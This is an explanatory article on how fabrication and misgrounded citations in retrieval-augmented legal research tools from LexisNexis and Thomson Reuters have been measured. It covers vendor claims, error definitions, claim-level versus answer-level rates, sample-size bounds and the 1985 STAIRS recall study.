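# Do Legal Research Tools That Retrieve Their Sources Still Fabricate? How It Has Been Measured

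## How the tools work and what their sellers have promised

Legal research means finding the statutes, regulations and court decisions that govern a question, so that a lawyer can cite them in court or rely on them when advising a client. In the United States, lawyers do much of this research in the databases of two companies, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. Since 2023, both companies and some smaller ones have sold assistants that take a question in ordinary English and return a written answer with citations.

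These assistants run on large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which can produce fluent but false statements. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first searches a collection of documents and then has a language model write an answer from the results. Several sellers have said that RAG keeps their products from making up law. Testing that claim takes some care, because checking whether a case supports the sentence that cites it is much harder than checking whether the case exists.

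### What a lawyer needs from a search

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, audited three such tools and found false or wrongly supported statements in 17% to 33% of answers, depending on the tool. One of their test questions will serve as a running example: does the Americans with Disabilities Act require an employer in the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals circuit covering Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, to accommodate a disability that makes it hard to get to work?

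A lawyer with this question wants a binding authority, meaning a source that the court hearing the case must follow. A Sixth Circuit decision binds the federal trial courts beneath it, and a US Supreme Court decision on federal law binds every court in the country. A ruling from another region's appeals court might persuade a judge in Ohio, who is free to disregard it.

A lawyer reading a decision looks for the holding, the point of law that the court decided. Opinions also recount the facts, both sides' arguments, and the lower court's ruling, sometimes at length before reversing it. Publishers' editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a case, to help readers find their way. Ju explains in *Retrieval-augmented generation in legal tech*, on a Thomson Reuters page, that headnotes carry no legal authority.

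The lawyer also has to know whether the decision is still good law, since a later court may have overruled it or a legislature may have changed the statute. Lawyers check this with citators, services that show how later decisions have treated a case. LexisNexis has Shepard's, which dates from 1873, and Westlaw has KeyCite. According to Ju, in *Redline comparison for AI legal research at small US law firms*, a yellow KeyCite flag marks a case that has negative references but has not been reversed or overruled, while a red flag means that at least one point in the case is no longer good law. A lawyer who sees a red flag still has to check which point is affected, because it may not be the one the lawyer needs.

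Legal argument depends on readers being able to look up what the writer cites. A fabricated authority (a case, statute, rule or quotation that does not exist) wastes the time of the judge and opposing lawyer who search for it, and if neither of them checks, a court may decide a dispute on law that does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York lawyer Steven A. Schwartz filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up and later faced sanctions for it, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, an article on a Harvard law journal's website. *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), by Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, points out that Schwartz submitted the brief without reading any of the cases he cited.

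### From question to answer

In that episode, ChatGPT was working closed-book, answering from its training alone. Without the text of the Sixth Circuit's decisions to consult, a closed-book model produces a likely continuation, which tends to be right for a famous case but may be a plausible invention for an obscure one. *AI on Trial*, a summary of the audit from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), cites earlier work in which general-purpose chatbots hallucinated (the field's loose word for making things up) on 58% to 82% of legal queries. A retrieval-augmented tool instead gives the model documents to read. The vendors publish few technical details, but the general sequence of steps is well known, and errors can occur at every step.

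The software first turns the question into something it can search with, such as a set of keywords or an embedding, which is a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Some tools have a language model rewrite the question or split it up first. In 2025, LexisNexis announced an "Orchestrator Agent" for breaking down complex questions, according to the legal technology news site LawNext, in *LexisNexis Introduces Protégé General AI and Expands Agentic AI Leadership* (2025). This step can go wrong because the words of a question may not name its legal issue. Magesh and colleagues asked Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a wrongful death suit after a plane crash. The legal issue was negligence, but the tool fetched material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent litigation. The researchers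 thought this was probably because it had done no legal analysis before querying its database.

The system then searches the collection by comparing the query with the documents, ranking them, and keeping those near the top. Recall is the share of all relevant documents in a collection that a search finds. Precision is the share of the documents found that are relevant. Suppose forty decisions bear on the commuting question and the search returns ten documents, eight of them relevant. Precision is then 80% and recall 20%. An answer written from those eight might read well, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the controlling Sixth Circuit case was among the thirty-two that the search missed.

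Ranking by similarity of text is especially risky in law, because two passages can sound alike but belong to different doctrines, states or decades. When the auditors asked for a definition of the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. A Thomson Reuters scientist whom Ju quotes says poor retrieval can be as bad as relying on the model's own memory, or worse. The company also warned users against requests that depend on high recall. According to LawNext's *Major Thomson Reuters News* (2023), when the company launched its first research assistant in 2023, it listed as unsupported any request to find *all* the cases that had granted a certain kind of judgment, or to make comparisons across many states.

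The software then selects passages from the documents it keeps and gives them to the model. A selected sentence can lose the context needed to interpret it. Lexis+ AI, for example, cited a Missouri case for a state law against unauthorized camping on public land. The opinion describes that law but then strikes it down, which the answer left out. Outsiders can't tell whether the selection of passages caused this error, because the tools in the audit showed users which documents they had retrieved but not which passages had gone to the model. For the same reason, when Lexis+ AI answered a question on bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax court deadlines, Magesh and colleagues could not say whether the excerpt had lacked the crucial information or the model had failed to use it.

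The model then receives the question, the passages and some instructions, typically to answer from the passages or decline, and writes a response. The instructions make a faithful answer more likely but don't guarantee one. If the passages state an exception but the model's training contained far more text about the general rule, the model may state the general rule instead. The model may also misread a passage. Asked about fraudulent loans, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research cited a real Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of its holding. In another answer, the search found the right text, but the model credited a court with recognizing the property rights of players in an online game when the cited passage was describing an announcement by the defendant.

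In the last step, the software links citations to the full documents and attaches the citator's signals. This step can expose an invented case, since a citation that matches nothing in the database gets no link. But it doesn't check whether the sentence containing the citation is accurate. When the auditors asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real but quite obscure opinion by another judge, with a link.

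Citator flags can also miss outdated law when the cited case has not itself been overturned. Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law, although the Supreme Court had discarded it in 2022. The link went to a different case that described the old test and had never been overturned. LexisNexis has since addressed this pattern with an "At Risk" signal for cases that relied on a decision another court later overruled (LexisNexis, 2025). Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software was adding citations in a second pass and dropping any with a red flag. If so, it was removing the citations readers needed to check the claims most likely to be false.

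In principle, retrieval can nearly eliminate invented cases, provided the software checks every citation against a complete database and withholds any that don't match. It can also keep answers current, if the database is current, and supply facts about obscure cases that a model would otherwise guess at. Checking that a source exists does much less to catch a made-up quotation from a real opinion or a made-up paragraph in a real set of rules. Westlaw's tool, for example, invented a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure, apparently based on a 1996 court decision it had retrieved. Nor does matching citations to a database show whether an authority governs in the Sixth Circuit or whether the model has reversed its holding. Some questions are also so new that no document answers them, and even a perfect search would not settle those.

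The newest products, which the industry calls "agentic", repeat this cycle. They plan, search, read, and search again. A later search can correct a bad first one, but it can also build on an earlier misreading, so repetition does not necessarily make the final answer more reliable.

### What the sellers promised in 2023 and 2024

The boldest claims came first. Casetext, a legal research company with early access to OpenAI's GPT-4, launched its assistant CoCounsel on March 1, 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *From capability to confidence*. Its marketing that year, quoted in the audit's preprint, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), stated that CoCounsel, unlike the most advanced language models, "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'". Casetext's *AI and machine learning experts, experienced attorneys* attributes GPT-4's weakness to its memory, which ended in September 2021 and included unreliable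 public data. It says Casetext's engineers therefore instructed the system to answer from actual passages in the company's legal database or not at all, "leaving no opportunity for CoCounsel to hallucinate".

That conclusion does not follow from the design, because a model told to rely on a passage can still misread it. The same post mentions a background process that screens CoCounsel's output for potential inaccuracies, which would be largely unnecessary if the opportunity for error were gone.

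Thomson Reuters announced in June 2023 that it would buy Casetext for $650 million. LexisNexis put Lexis+ AI on general sale in the United States on October 25, before Thomson Reuters had its own research assistant ready. In the headline of its press release, LexisNexis promised "Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations", but in the body it made the weaker claim that the product "minimizes the risk of invented content, or hallucinations" (LexisNexis, 2023).

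On November 15, Thomson Reuters (2023) followed with AI-Assisted Research on Westlaw Precision. In the company's *Introducing AI-Assisted Research*, product manager Erik Lindberg described hallucinations as plausible but completely false responses and said, "We avoid that by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". But at the launch briefing, Dahn told reporters that "Hallucination-free is a relatively low bar", because an answer can invent nothing and still be wrong. LawNext, which reported the remark, also quoted a notice on the tool's welcome page that it "can occasionally produce inaccuracies". In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said in an interview that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues listed this statement with the others as a claim that needed evidence.

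LexisNexis explained its headline claim in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations* (2024). Serena Wellen, a vice president of product management, wrote that "our promise is not perfection", but that the company did promise that every citation with a link would be free of hallucination. She added that no tool could be fully accurate and that users should always review any citation without a link.

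Read strictly, the 2023 headline was also about linked citations, but a lawyer could reasonably have taken it to mean that the linked cases would support the answer. Wellen's version does not clearly promise that. Read narrowly, it guarantees only that a link leads to a real document, which is almost bound to be true because the software can link only to documents the company holds. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool would meet this standard if it answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*.

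Later statements from LexisNexis fit the narrow reading. In its 2025 account of Shepard's, the company promised not to link to unverified citations, and in the same passage told lawyers to vet every linked citation before using it. It also listed, among the errors that AI produces, real cases with misdescribed holdings or fabricated quotations. In May 2026 the company added Shepard's Verify, which checks the citations in a draft and confirms that a cited authority, in the company's words, "exists and is retrievable". LawNext's *LexisNexis Expands Lexis+ with Protégé* (2026) inferred that the feature apparently cannot confirm whether the authority supports the point.

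Thomson Reuters retreated more openly. After the audit appeared, the company said its internal tests had found AI-Assisted Research about 90% accurate on the kinds of question its customers ask. In August 2024 Dahn wrote that even with RAG it would be "quite some time before answers are completely free of errors". He wanted to replace the word "hallucination" with "errors" because, he said, customers care at least as much about real cases that are wrong for the question as about invented ones. He added that even at a 1% error rate lawyers would have to check every answer, since they could not know which ones were wrong. That makes it harder to sell the tools as a way to save time, but Dahn argued that lawyers already check secondary sources such as treatises in the same way and find them worth having.

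### The products on sale in 2026

Both companies have since replaced the products these promises were about. Thomson Reuters (2025) launched CoCounsel Legal on August 5, 2025. Its Deep Research feature plans an inquiry in several steps and carries it out with Westlaw's research tools. A rebuilt version runs on software for AI agents from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It was in beta by April 2026, when an executive compared how it works to how a senior associate works, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Next Gen CoCounsel To Offer ‘Fiduciary-Grade’ Legal AI* (2026). LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Opens Early Access to the Next Generation of CoCounsel Legal* (2026) reported that US customers could switch to it from June and that the full release was due in August.

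LexisNexis released an assistant named Protégé in January 2025, according to *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (LLRX, 2026). In February 2026, Lexis+ AI became Lexis+ with Protégé (*LexisNexis Launches Lexis+ with Protégé, Replacing Lexis+ AI*, LawNext, 2026). Test results from 2024 therefore describe tools that lawyers can no longer buy in that form.

Current marketing is more careful about error, but its claims are just as ambitious. Thomson Reuters (2026) uses the phrase "Fiduciary-Grade AI" to mean, among other things, that every citation is traceable and that the system relies on verified sources "from the very first step of the reasoning". On the company's page about RAG, Ju credits the method with "dramatically reducing hallucination risk" and puts CoCounsel Legal's accuracy on legal tasks above 95%. The test results on that page cover four skills, with fewer than a hundred cases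 for each. Only one, searching a database, looks much like legal research. The pass rate for summarizing was 90.6%.

The LexisNexis product page for Lexis+ with Protégé now says that users can verify citations through Shepard's, "helping ensure authority and reliability", and does not use the words "hallucination-free". The page describes two configurations. Protégé Legal AI bases all its responses on LexisNexis sources. Protégé General AI gives access to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and its users can choose to draw on the open web. LawNext's *LexisNexis Unveils the Next Generation of Its Protégé General AI* (2025) reports that, in General AI, the Shepard's software verifies and links whatever it recognizes as a legal citation after the model has written its answer. Because the two configurations produce answers in rather different ways, a test of one is weak evidence about the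 other.

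## What counts as fabrication and how to count it

A vendor's claim that its tool has eliminated hallucinations covers every answer the tool will ever give, so one hallucinated answer disproves it, however many correct answers the tool gives. Someone testing the claim can therefore choose hard questions, as Magesh and colleagues did to find out whether retrieval had solved the problem. They wrote that their figures do not estimate how often the tools fail across all the questions lawyers ask, since only the vendors know what those questions are.

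Few buyers take "eliminated" so literally. A law firm mostly wants to know whether errors are rare enough to stop looking for them, which depends on the error rate. Calculating that rate requires deciding which faults count, whether to count them per answer or per statement, how to treat questions the tool declines, and how many questions are enough. Any of these decisions can change the result severalfold for the same tool.

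### Sorting the answers

The scheme in *Hallucination-Free?* starts with whether the answer is true. An answer is correct if what it says is accurate and relevant, and incorrect if it contains any inaccurate information at all. If the tool declines to answer or replies with something irrelevant, that is a refusal. The graders then look at the citations, but only in the correct answers. A correct answer is grounded if its key statements cite sources that support them, misgrounded if the cited sources do not support them or do not apply, and ungrounded if it gives no citations for them. The researchers illustrate the labels with possible answers to a question about whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. (It does, under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Obergefell v. Hodges*. *Miranda v. Arizona* is about police questioning.)

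| Answer | Labels | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | Correct, grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda* | Correct, misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct, ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No, there is no such right | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |

An ungrounded answer is counted with the refusals because it leaves out the authority that the lawyer needs. It is not labeled "hallucinated", since it makes no false assertion about a source.

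Under this scheme, an answer with a single wrong date counts as incorrect, even if the rest is a full page of good analysis. But an accurate answer counts as correct even if it covers only part of the question. For example, a reply to the commuting question could pass if it accurately described an employer's general duty to accommodate disabilities and gave a good citation, without addressing the commute.

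Computer scientists usually call an answer "grounded" if it sticks to the documents the system retrieved, whether or not those were the right documents. Suppose the search for the commuting question returns only a decision from another circuit, and the model summarizes it faithfully but presents it as the rule in Ohio. A computer scientist could call that answer grounded, while Magesh and colleagues would call it misgrounded. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) defends keeping retrieval errors out of the definition of hallucination because searching and staying faithful to a text are different abilities and need separate tests. That makes sense for an engineer deciding which part to repair, but the lawyer gets the wrong law either way. A tool could score 100% on groundedness in the engineer's sense even if its search returned the wrong state's cases every time.

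Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, would go further than the audit did. In their main example, someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. The tool answers yes and cites a federal rule that does set a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. But the next part of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the answer is wrong even though the cited rule is real and on topic.

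That answer would also count as incorrect under the audit's scheme. Taranukhin and Shwartz add a separate grade for how the tool handled the gap in its knowledge. This grade records whether the tool should have asked for a missing fact, given a narrower answer, warned the user or declined. They have tried their labels on only 18 answers, which they wrote themselves, so how a real product would score is still unknown.

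### Five ways to get a citation wrong

A citation to an American case gives the names of the parties, the volume and page where the opinion begins, usually the court and year, and often a pincite. Each of these can be wrong on its own. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) list five faults, drawn from court cases that discuss such errors.

The most obvious fault is a non-existent citation, such as the "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" that a plaintiff without a lawyer cited in Nevada. In a case name mismatch, the name and the number belong to different cases. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a case from a federal court in New York. An incorrect pincite points to a page of the right case that does not support the claim. A verbatim misquote puts quotation marks around words that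 the opinion does not contain, as a plaintiff in Colorado did with the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO*. Content misrepresentation is citing a real case for something it does not establish. A filing in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about pleading the exact words of a defamatory statement, a subject the opinion does not discuss. One citation can have several of these faults.

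Even a check for whether a cited source exists can be strict or loose. Westlaw's tool invented a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure, and a check that only confirmed that the Rules exist would pass that paragraph. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore ask anyone who publishes an existence check to state how strict it is.

Other classifications divide errors slightly differently. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test for legal AI agents, separates a made-up article of a civil code from a real article whose content the model misdescribes. It also has categories for a correct article cited with the wrong paragraph number and for confusion about which of two laws outranks the other.

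Liu and colleagues counted only non-existent and mismatched citations when they measured how often ChatGPT models get citations wrong. They called the result a conservative lower bound because it left out real cases cited for propositions they do not support.

### One set of answers, two rates

The results below are for a hypothetical tool that answers 100 legal questions. The narrow definition counts an answer as a fabrication only if it cites an authority that does not exist. The broad definition comes from the audit.

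| What the tool did | Answers | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated the law correctly with a supporting citation | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Stated the law correctly with no citation | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Declined to answer | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cited a case that does not exist | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Misstated the law and cited real cases | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Stated the law correctly but cited a real case that does not support it | 8 | 0 | 8 |
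| Total | 100 | 1 | 20 |

Using the same hundred answers, the seller could accurately advertise a hallucination rate of 1%, while a critic could accurately say that the tool hallucinates on 20% of questions.

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) sorts claims about New York court decisions into supported, refuted and not found. If the court affirmed, a claim that it reversed is refuted. A claim about the length of a prison sentence is not found if the opinion never gives the length, though the claim may well be true. Researchers have to choose whether to count claims that are not found as hallucinations, and some publish two rates, one that includes them and one under a stricter definition that leaves them out.

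Real systems show a similar gap. Fan and colleagues asked models from late 2025 questions about research papers and checked separately whether each cited source was real and whether it supported the claim. With web search on, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed the reference check on 6.4% of claims and the content check on 51.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed them on 7.0% and 29.5%. Web search reduced reference failures by more than three quarters for both models, but reduced content failures by only about 30% for GPT-5.2 and 65% for Claude. The researchers attribute the content failures partly to the models' inability to open PDF files from the links they found, which would matter less in a legal database that holds the full text. Still, these results fit the idea that retrieval is most effective at reducing the errors counted under the narrow definition.

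There are still good reasons to prefer the narrow definition. Anyone with access to a complete database can check whether a case exists, and two people who check should nearly always agree. Whether a case supports a sentence is often open to argument. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, points out that some legal questions have several viable answers. Comparing the model's answer with a lawyer's shows little about whether the model is right, because another lawyer might have answered differently. Under the broad definition, a grader with firm views on a disputed question could mark a reasonable answer as a hallucination.

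Taranukhin and Shwartz expect annotators to agree more about whether a source exists than about some kinds of support. Limited evidence from Fan and colleagues shows little difference. Two graduate students checked about 120 claims and agreed on 93.5% of the references and 92.5% of the contents. But those claims came from answers about research papers, which probably leave less room for disagreement than law does.

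The narrow definition also matches one common use of "hallucination." Magesh and colleagues cite an interview in which a Thomson Reuters executive appeared to reserve the word for invented authorities and to treat accuracy as a separate matter. Lawyers also misread cases, and it is fair to ask why the same mistake should have a different name when software makes it.

The main argument for the broad definition is that it counts the errors that can hurt the user. A lawyer who cites a Supreme Court case for the opposite of its holding may be in as much trouble as one who cites a case that does not exist, and is less likely to notice the mistake in time. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than outright fabrication for this reason. A developer can also get a low rate under the narrow definition by blocking citations that don't match a known source, without making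 the tool's statements of law any more accurate.

The broad rate is the more useful of the two for a lawyer deciding how much to check, but it counts a misdated case the same as a holding stated as its opposite. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that groundedness may be a matter of degree, and that an overruled case, which they code as misgrounded, can still be a helpful place to start. Most of the dispute goes away if researchers publish a separate count for each kind of fault, because readers can then add up the ones they care about.

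### Counting answers or counting claims

The measure so far has been the answer-level rate, which is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim. The claim-level rate is the share of all claims that are hallucinated, and it is usually much lower. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports both rates for a set of experimental systems. One of the best, answering questions about the European Union's data protection law, had a claim-level rate of 1.5% and an answer-level rate of 20.1%.

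The gap is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that each claim is wrong with probability p, and that an error in one claim makes an error in the next no more or less likely. The chance that a claim is right is 1 − p, and the chance that all n claims in an answer are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. So the answer contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1.5%, an answer with five claims fails about 7% of the time. An answer with 18 claims, roughly the average for that system, fails about 24% of the time, and one with 50 claims fails more than half the time.

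The formula's 24% is somewhat above the 20.1% that Das and colleagues observed, partly because errors cluster. The system made 51 hallucinated claims across 149 answers, but only 30 answers contained any. If the claims had been spread at random, about 43 answers would have contained at least one. That is more than 24% of the answers because the 51 claims are about 1.9% of all claims, while the published 1.5% seems to be an average of each answer's own rate. Some of the clustering may be due to the answers varying a lot in length, since longer answers have room for more errors.

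Clustering can matter far more than this. If 100 answers have 18 claims each and 27 of the 1,800 claims are false, the share of false claims is again 1.5%. The number of answers that fail can range from 27, if each false claim is in a different answer, to two, if the false claims are packed into as few answers as possible.

Errors in retrieval tools probably cluster to some extent, because when a search fetches the wrong documents, every claim the model bases on them can be wrong. Readers may notice clustered errors more easily than scattered ones, since an answer about the wrong subject tends to look odder than one false sentence among seventeen true ones. In the example from Das and colleagues, half of the 30 faulty answers had only one hallucinated claim.

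Length also complicates comparisons between products. In the audit, Westlaw's tool averaged 350 words per answer and Lexis+ AI averaged 219, excluding refusals. Their answer-level rates were about 33% and 17%, and Magesh and colleagues note that longer answers contain more statements that could be false. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, and errors are independent, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to match Westlaw's would raise its rate from 17% to about 26%. By this rough calculation, length could account for a little over half of the gap, and Westlaw's tool would still make more errors per claim.

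A developer can make a tool look more accurate by shortening its answers, which lowers the answer-level rate, or by padding them with obvious truths, which lowers the claim-level rate. Taranukhin and Shwartz try to prevent the padding by counting only "consequential" claims, which in a tool for lawyers are the statements that would need a citation in a memo or brief. Fan and colleagues instead sample up to five claims from each response, so that long and short answers carry similar weight.

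Researchers who count claims also have to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. "The Sixth Circuit held in 2015 that employers need not change an employee's shift" could be one claim or three (the court, the year and the holding). If only the year is wrong, the claim-level rate for that sentence is 100% when it is counted as one claim and 33% when it is counted as three. Claim-level rates from two studies are comparable only if both split sentences in much the same way.

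### When the tool declines

A tool that refuses every question never hallucinates. Suppose a second imaginary tool declines 60 of the same 100 questions, answers 30 well and hallucinates on 10. It hallucinates on 10% of the questions asked, half the first tool's 20%, but on 25% of the questions it answers (10 of 40), slightly more than the first tool's 21% (20 of 94). It also gives fewer than half as many good answers. Magesh and colleagues publish both kinds of rate, which matters because one of the products they tested left well over half of the questions without a complete answer.

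Declining is sometimes the right response, as when a question asks for the notable opinions of a judge who never existed. On questions with a false premise, the audit's graders scored a refusal as correct if the tool mentioned that it had found no relevant sources. Taranukhin and Shwartz would also reward a partial answer, in which the tool explains the general steps for filing an appeal but says that it cannot give the deadline without knowing the jurisdiction. Such a reply does not fit well into a scheme whose only categories are "answered" and "refused".

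### How many questions are enough

A tool that never fails in a test could still have a true failure rate above zero, because one that fails rarely will often pass a short test by luck. If the rate is r, the chance of no failures in n independent questions is (1 − r)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives the highest rate not ruled out, approximately 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

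Even if the tool had made no errors on the audit's 202 questions, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been about 1.5%. To lower that bound to 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 questions with no failures. At a firm whose lawyers ask 10,000 questions a week, a 0.1% failure rate would still mean about ten bad answers a week.

A test that size would take people a long time to grade. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a careful set of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time. At the same pace, 3,000 questions would take 1,500 to 3,000 hours, or very roughly one to two years of full-time work for one person. Showing that a tool has *not* eliminated errors takes much less work, because one good example is enough.

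Results from small subsets are especially uncertain. In tests by Das and colleagues, the system described above made no errors on eight false-premise questions about data protection law. With so few questions, 3/n is a poor approximation, and an exact calculation puts the upper bound on the error rate at 31%. The same system later failed on eight of 26 new false-premise questions from a legal expert, which is also 31%. The new questions may have been harder, but the first result had not ruled out a rate that high.

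The bound also assumes that the questions resemble the ones users will ask and that the graders catch every error. If they miss one error in five, the bound for 202 questions rises by a quarter, from 1.5% to nearly 1.9%. The questions must also be independent. Twenty versions of the commuting question with different employers provide less evidence than twenty questions from different areas of law, because a tool that gets one version right will probably get the others right too.

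### Asking the same question again

Language models can answer the same question differently when asked again. Developers often have them choose words partly at random, and some variation remains even at the lowest randomness setting, possibly because of tiny differences in how the computers order their calculations. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three leading models of the time on 500 federal appeals on which the judges had disagreed. Each model read a summary of the facts and both sides' arguments, then answered which side should win. It got every question 20 times, on the most repeatable settings available. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

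These were deliberately close cases, and the models are now old. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found that they weighed the arguments differently but contained no unsound analysis, so the experiment shows unstable judgment rather than fabrication. Newer models still vary from one round to the next in how well they support their claims, at least in medicine. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) put the same clinical questions to each model in three rounds and scored how well quotations from sources supported the answers. GPT-5.4 scored 75.6, 81.3 and 78.5. If two products are only three or four points apart, a single round could easily rank them in the wrong order.

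Repeating a question matters most when the error is intermittent. If a tool fails on a question one time in ten, a tester who asks it once has a 10% chance of seeing the failure, while one who asks it 20 times has an 88% chance of seeing it at least once. For the same reason, a vendor that reruns a question from a published failure and gets a good answer has not shown that it fixed anything. Magesh and colleagues warn that even a real fix for one question may leave the underlying weakness in place.

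However, asking 150 questions 20 times each does not bring the upper bound down to 0.1%, even though it produces 3,000 answers, because the tool has still been tested on only 150 different questions. Researchers can account for this with clustered standard errors, which treat answers to the same question as related. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, uses them with three runs of every system.

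With commercial products, the repeats also need to be close together in time, because the product may change between them. Magesh and colleagues noticed the tools' responses changing during their study, particularly those of Lexis+ AI, and could not tell whether the vendor had changed its own software or the underlying language model had changed.

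## The 1985 STAIRS experiment: how much lawyers' searches missed

All the measures so far examine only what a tool wrote, so they don't count relevant decisions that the search never found. To measure that kind of failure, researchers have to look for the missing documents themselves, which is slow and expensive. The best-known attempt on a large collection is Blair and Maron's 1985 study, *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, which tested how well two lawyers and two paralegals could find evidence for a lawsuit with STAIRS, an IBM search program. The lawyers wanted at least 75% of the relevant documents and believed they were getting them, but on average they got about 20%.

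### The lawsuit and the searches

STAIRS (Storage and Information Retrieval System) was a full-text system, which could find any word in the stored text. Users could combine words with AND, OR and NOT, and could require two words to appear in the same sentence or side by side. Full-text search appealed to law firms with huge cases because nobody had to read the documents first and label them by subject.

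*STAIRS Redux*, Blair's (1996) look back at the study, describes the case as a $237 million suit by the City of San Francisco against the contractors who built BART, the Bay Area's rail system, over cost overruns, missed deadlines and poor performance. One issue was an accident in which a computerized train failed to stop at the end of the line, according to a summary quoted in *Blair and Maron Must Die*, a post on the blog of the software vendor Logikcull.

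The defense had just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages on paper. STAIRS held only the parts that editors considered most significant, a little over 100,000 pages, as Blair (1986) explains in *Full Text Retrieval*. The four searchers had spent a year choosing these documents from a larger set, so they had already seen them all.

The two lawyers, the principal defense attorneys, wrote 51 requests for information. Paralegals who knew the case and STAIRS turned each request into queries and searched until they had documents they thought would satisfy it. The lawyer graded photocopies of these documents as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and the first three grades counted as relevant. If the lawyer wanted more, the paralegal revised the query and searched again, and many queries went through ten or more revisions. Work on a request ended only when the lawyer stated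 in writing that the results were satisfactory. Blair and Maron took this to mean that the lawyer believed the search had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. The lawyers had chosen that figure themselves, and they also wanted every vital document.

The suit had settled shortly before the test, so nobody's defense depended on these searches, and the lawyers may have accepted the results a little sooner than they would have before a trial. But the company and IBM both had reason to want a good result. The company had other large suits pending, and Blair writes that the company had helped bring about the settlement by convincing the city that it had better control of its documents.

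### What the searches found

Blair and Maron calculated results for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Precision averaged 79.0%, so about four in five of the retrieved documents were relevant. Recall, the share of relevant documents that a search found, averaged 20.0% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. Only one of the 40 searches reached the 75% recall that the lawyers had asked for, and half had recall below 15%. In nine searches every retrieved document was relevant, but none of them found more than 18.9% of the relevant documents.

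An average over all relevant documents could mislead if the searches found the important ones and missed only the marginal ones. Blair published the results by grade of relevance the following year.

| Documents counted as relevant | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Vital, satisfactory and marginally relevant | 20.0% | 79.0% |
| Vital and satisfactory | 25.3% | 56.6% |
| Vital only | 48.2% | 18.2% |

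The searches did better on vital documents but still missed about half of them (recall was 48.2%). That figure leaves out 13 requests for which neither the lawyers' searches nor the researchers' samples found any vital documents. If the collection held at least one vital document for each of those requests, recall would fall to 32.6%.

The low recall was not obviously the paralegals' fault. The researchers picked five completed requests at random and had the lawyer who wrote each one redo the search at the terminal. Recall averaged 15.2% for the lawyers and 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only five requests.

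### How to estimate what a search missed

Precision is easy to calculate because someone can read everything the search returned. Calculating recall also requires the number of relevant documents the search missed, and reading 40,000 documents forty times to count them is impractical. The usual solution is to read a random sample of the unretrieved documents and scale up the number of relevant ones found.

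Suppose a search finds 150 relevant documents and leaves 39,800 documents unretrieved. A lawyer reads a random 1,000 of those and finds that 15 are relevant, which is 1.5%. If the same share holds for the rest, the search missed about 0.015 × 39,800 = 597 relevant documents. Recall is then

150 / (150 + 597) ≈ 20%.

Another random sample of 1,000 might have contained ten relevant documents, or twenty. An exact calculation puts the true share of relevant documents between about 0.84% and 2.46%, with 95% confidence. The search therefore missed between roughly 335 and 980 relevant documents, which gives a recall between about 13% and 31%. Even the top of that range is far below 75%. For recall to be 75%, the search could have missed only 50 relevant documents, and a sample of 1,000 would then contain one or two of them on average.

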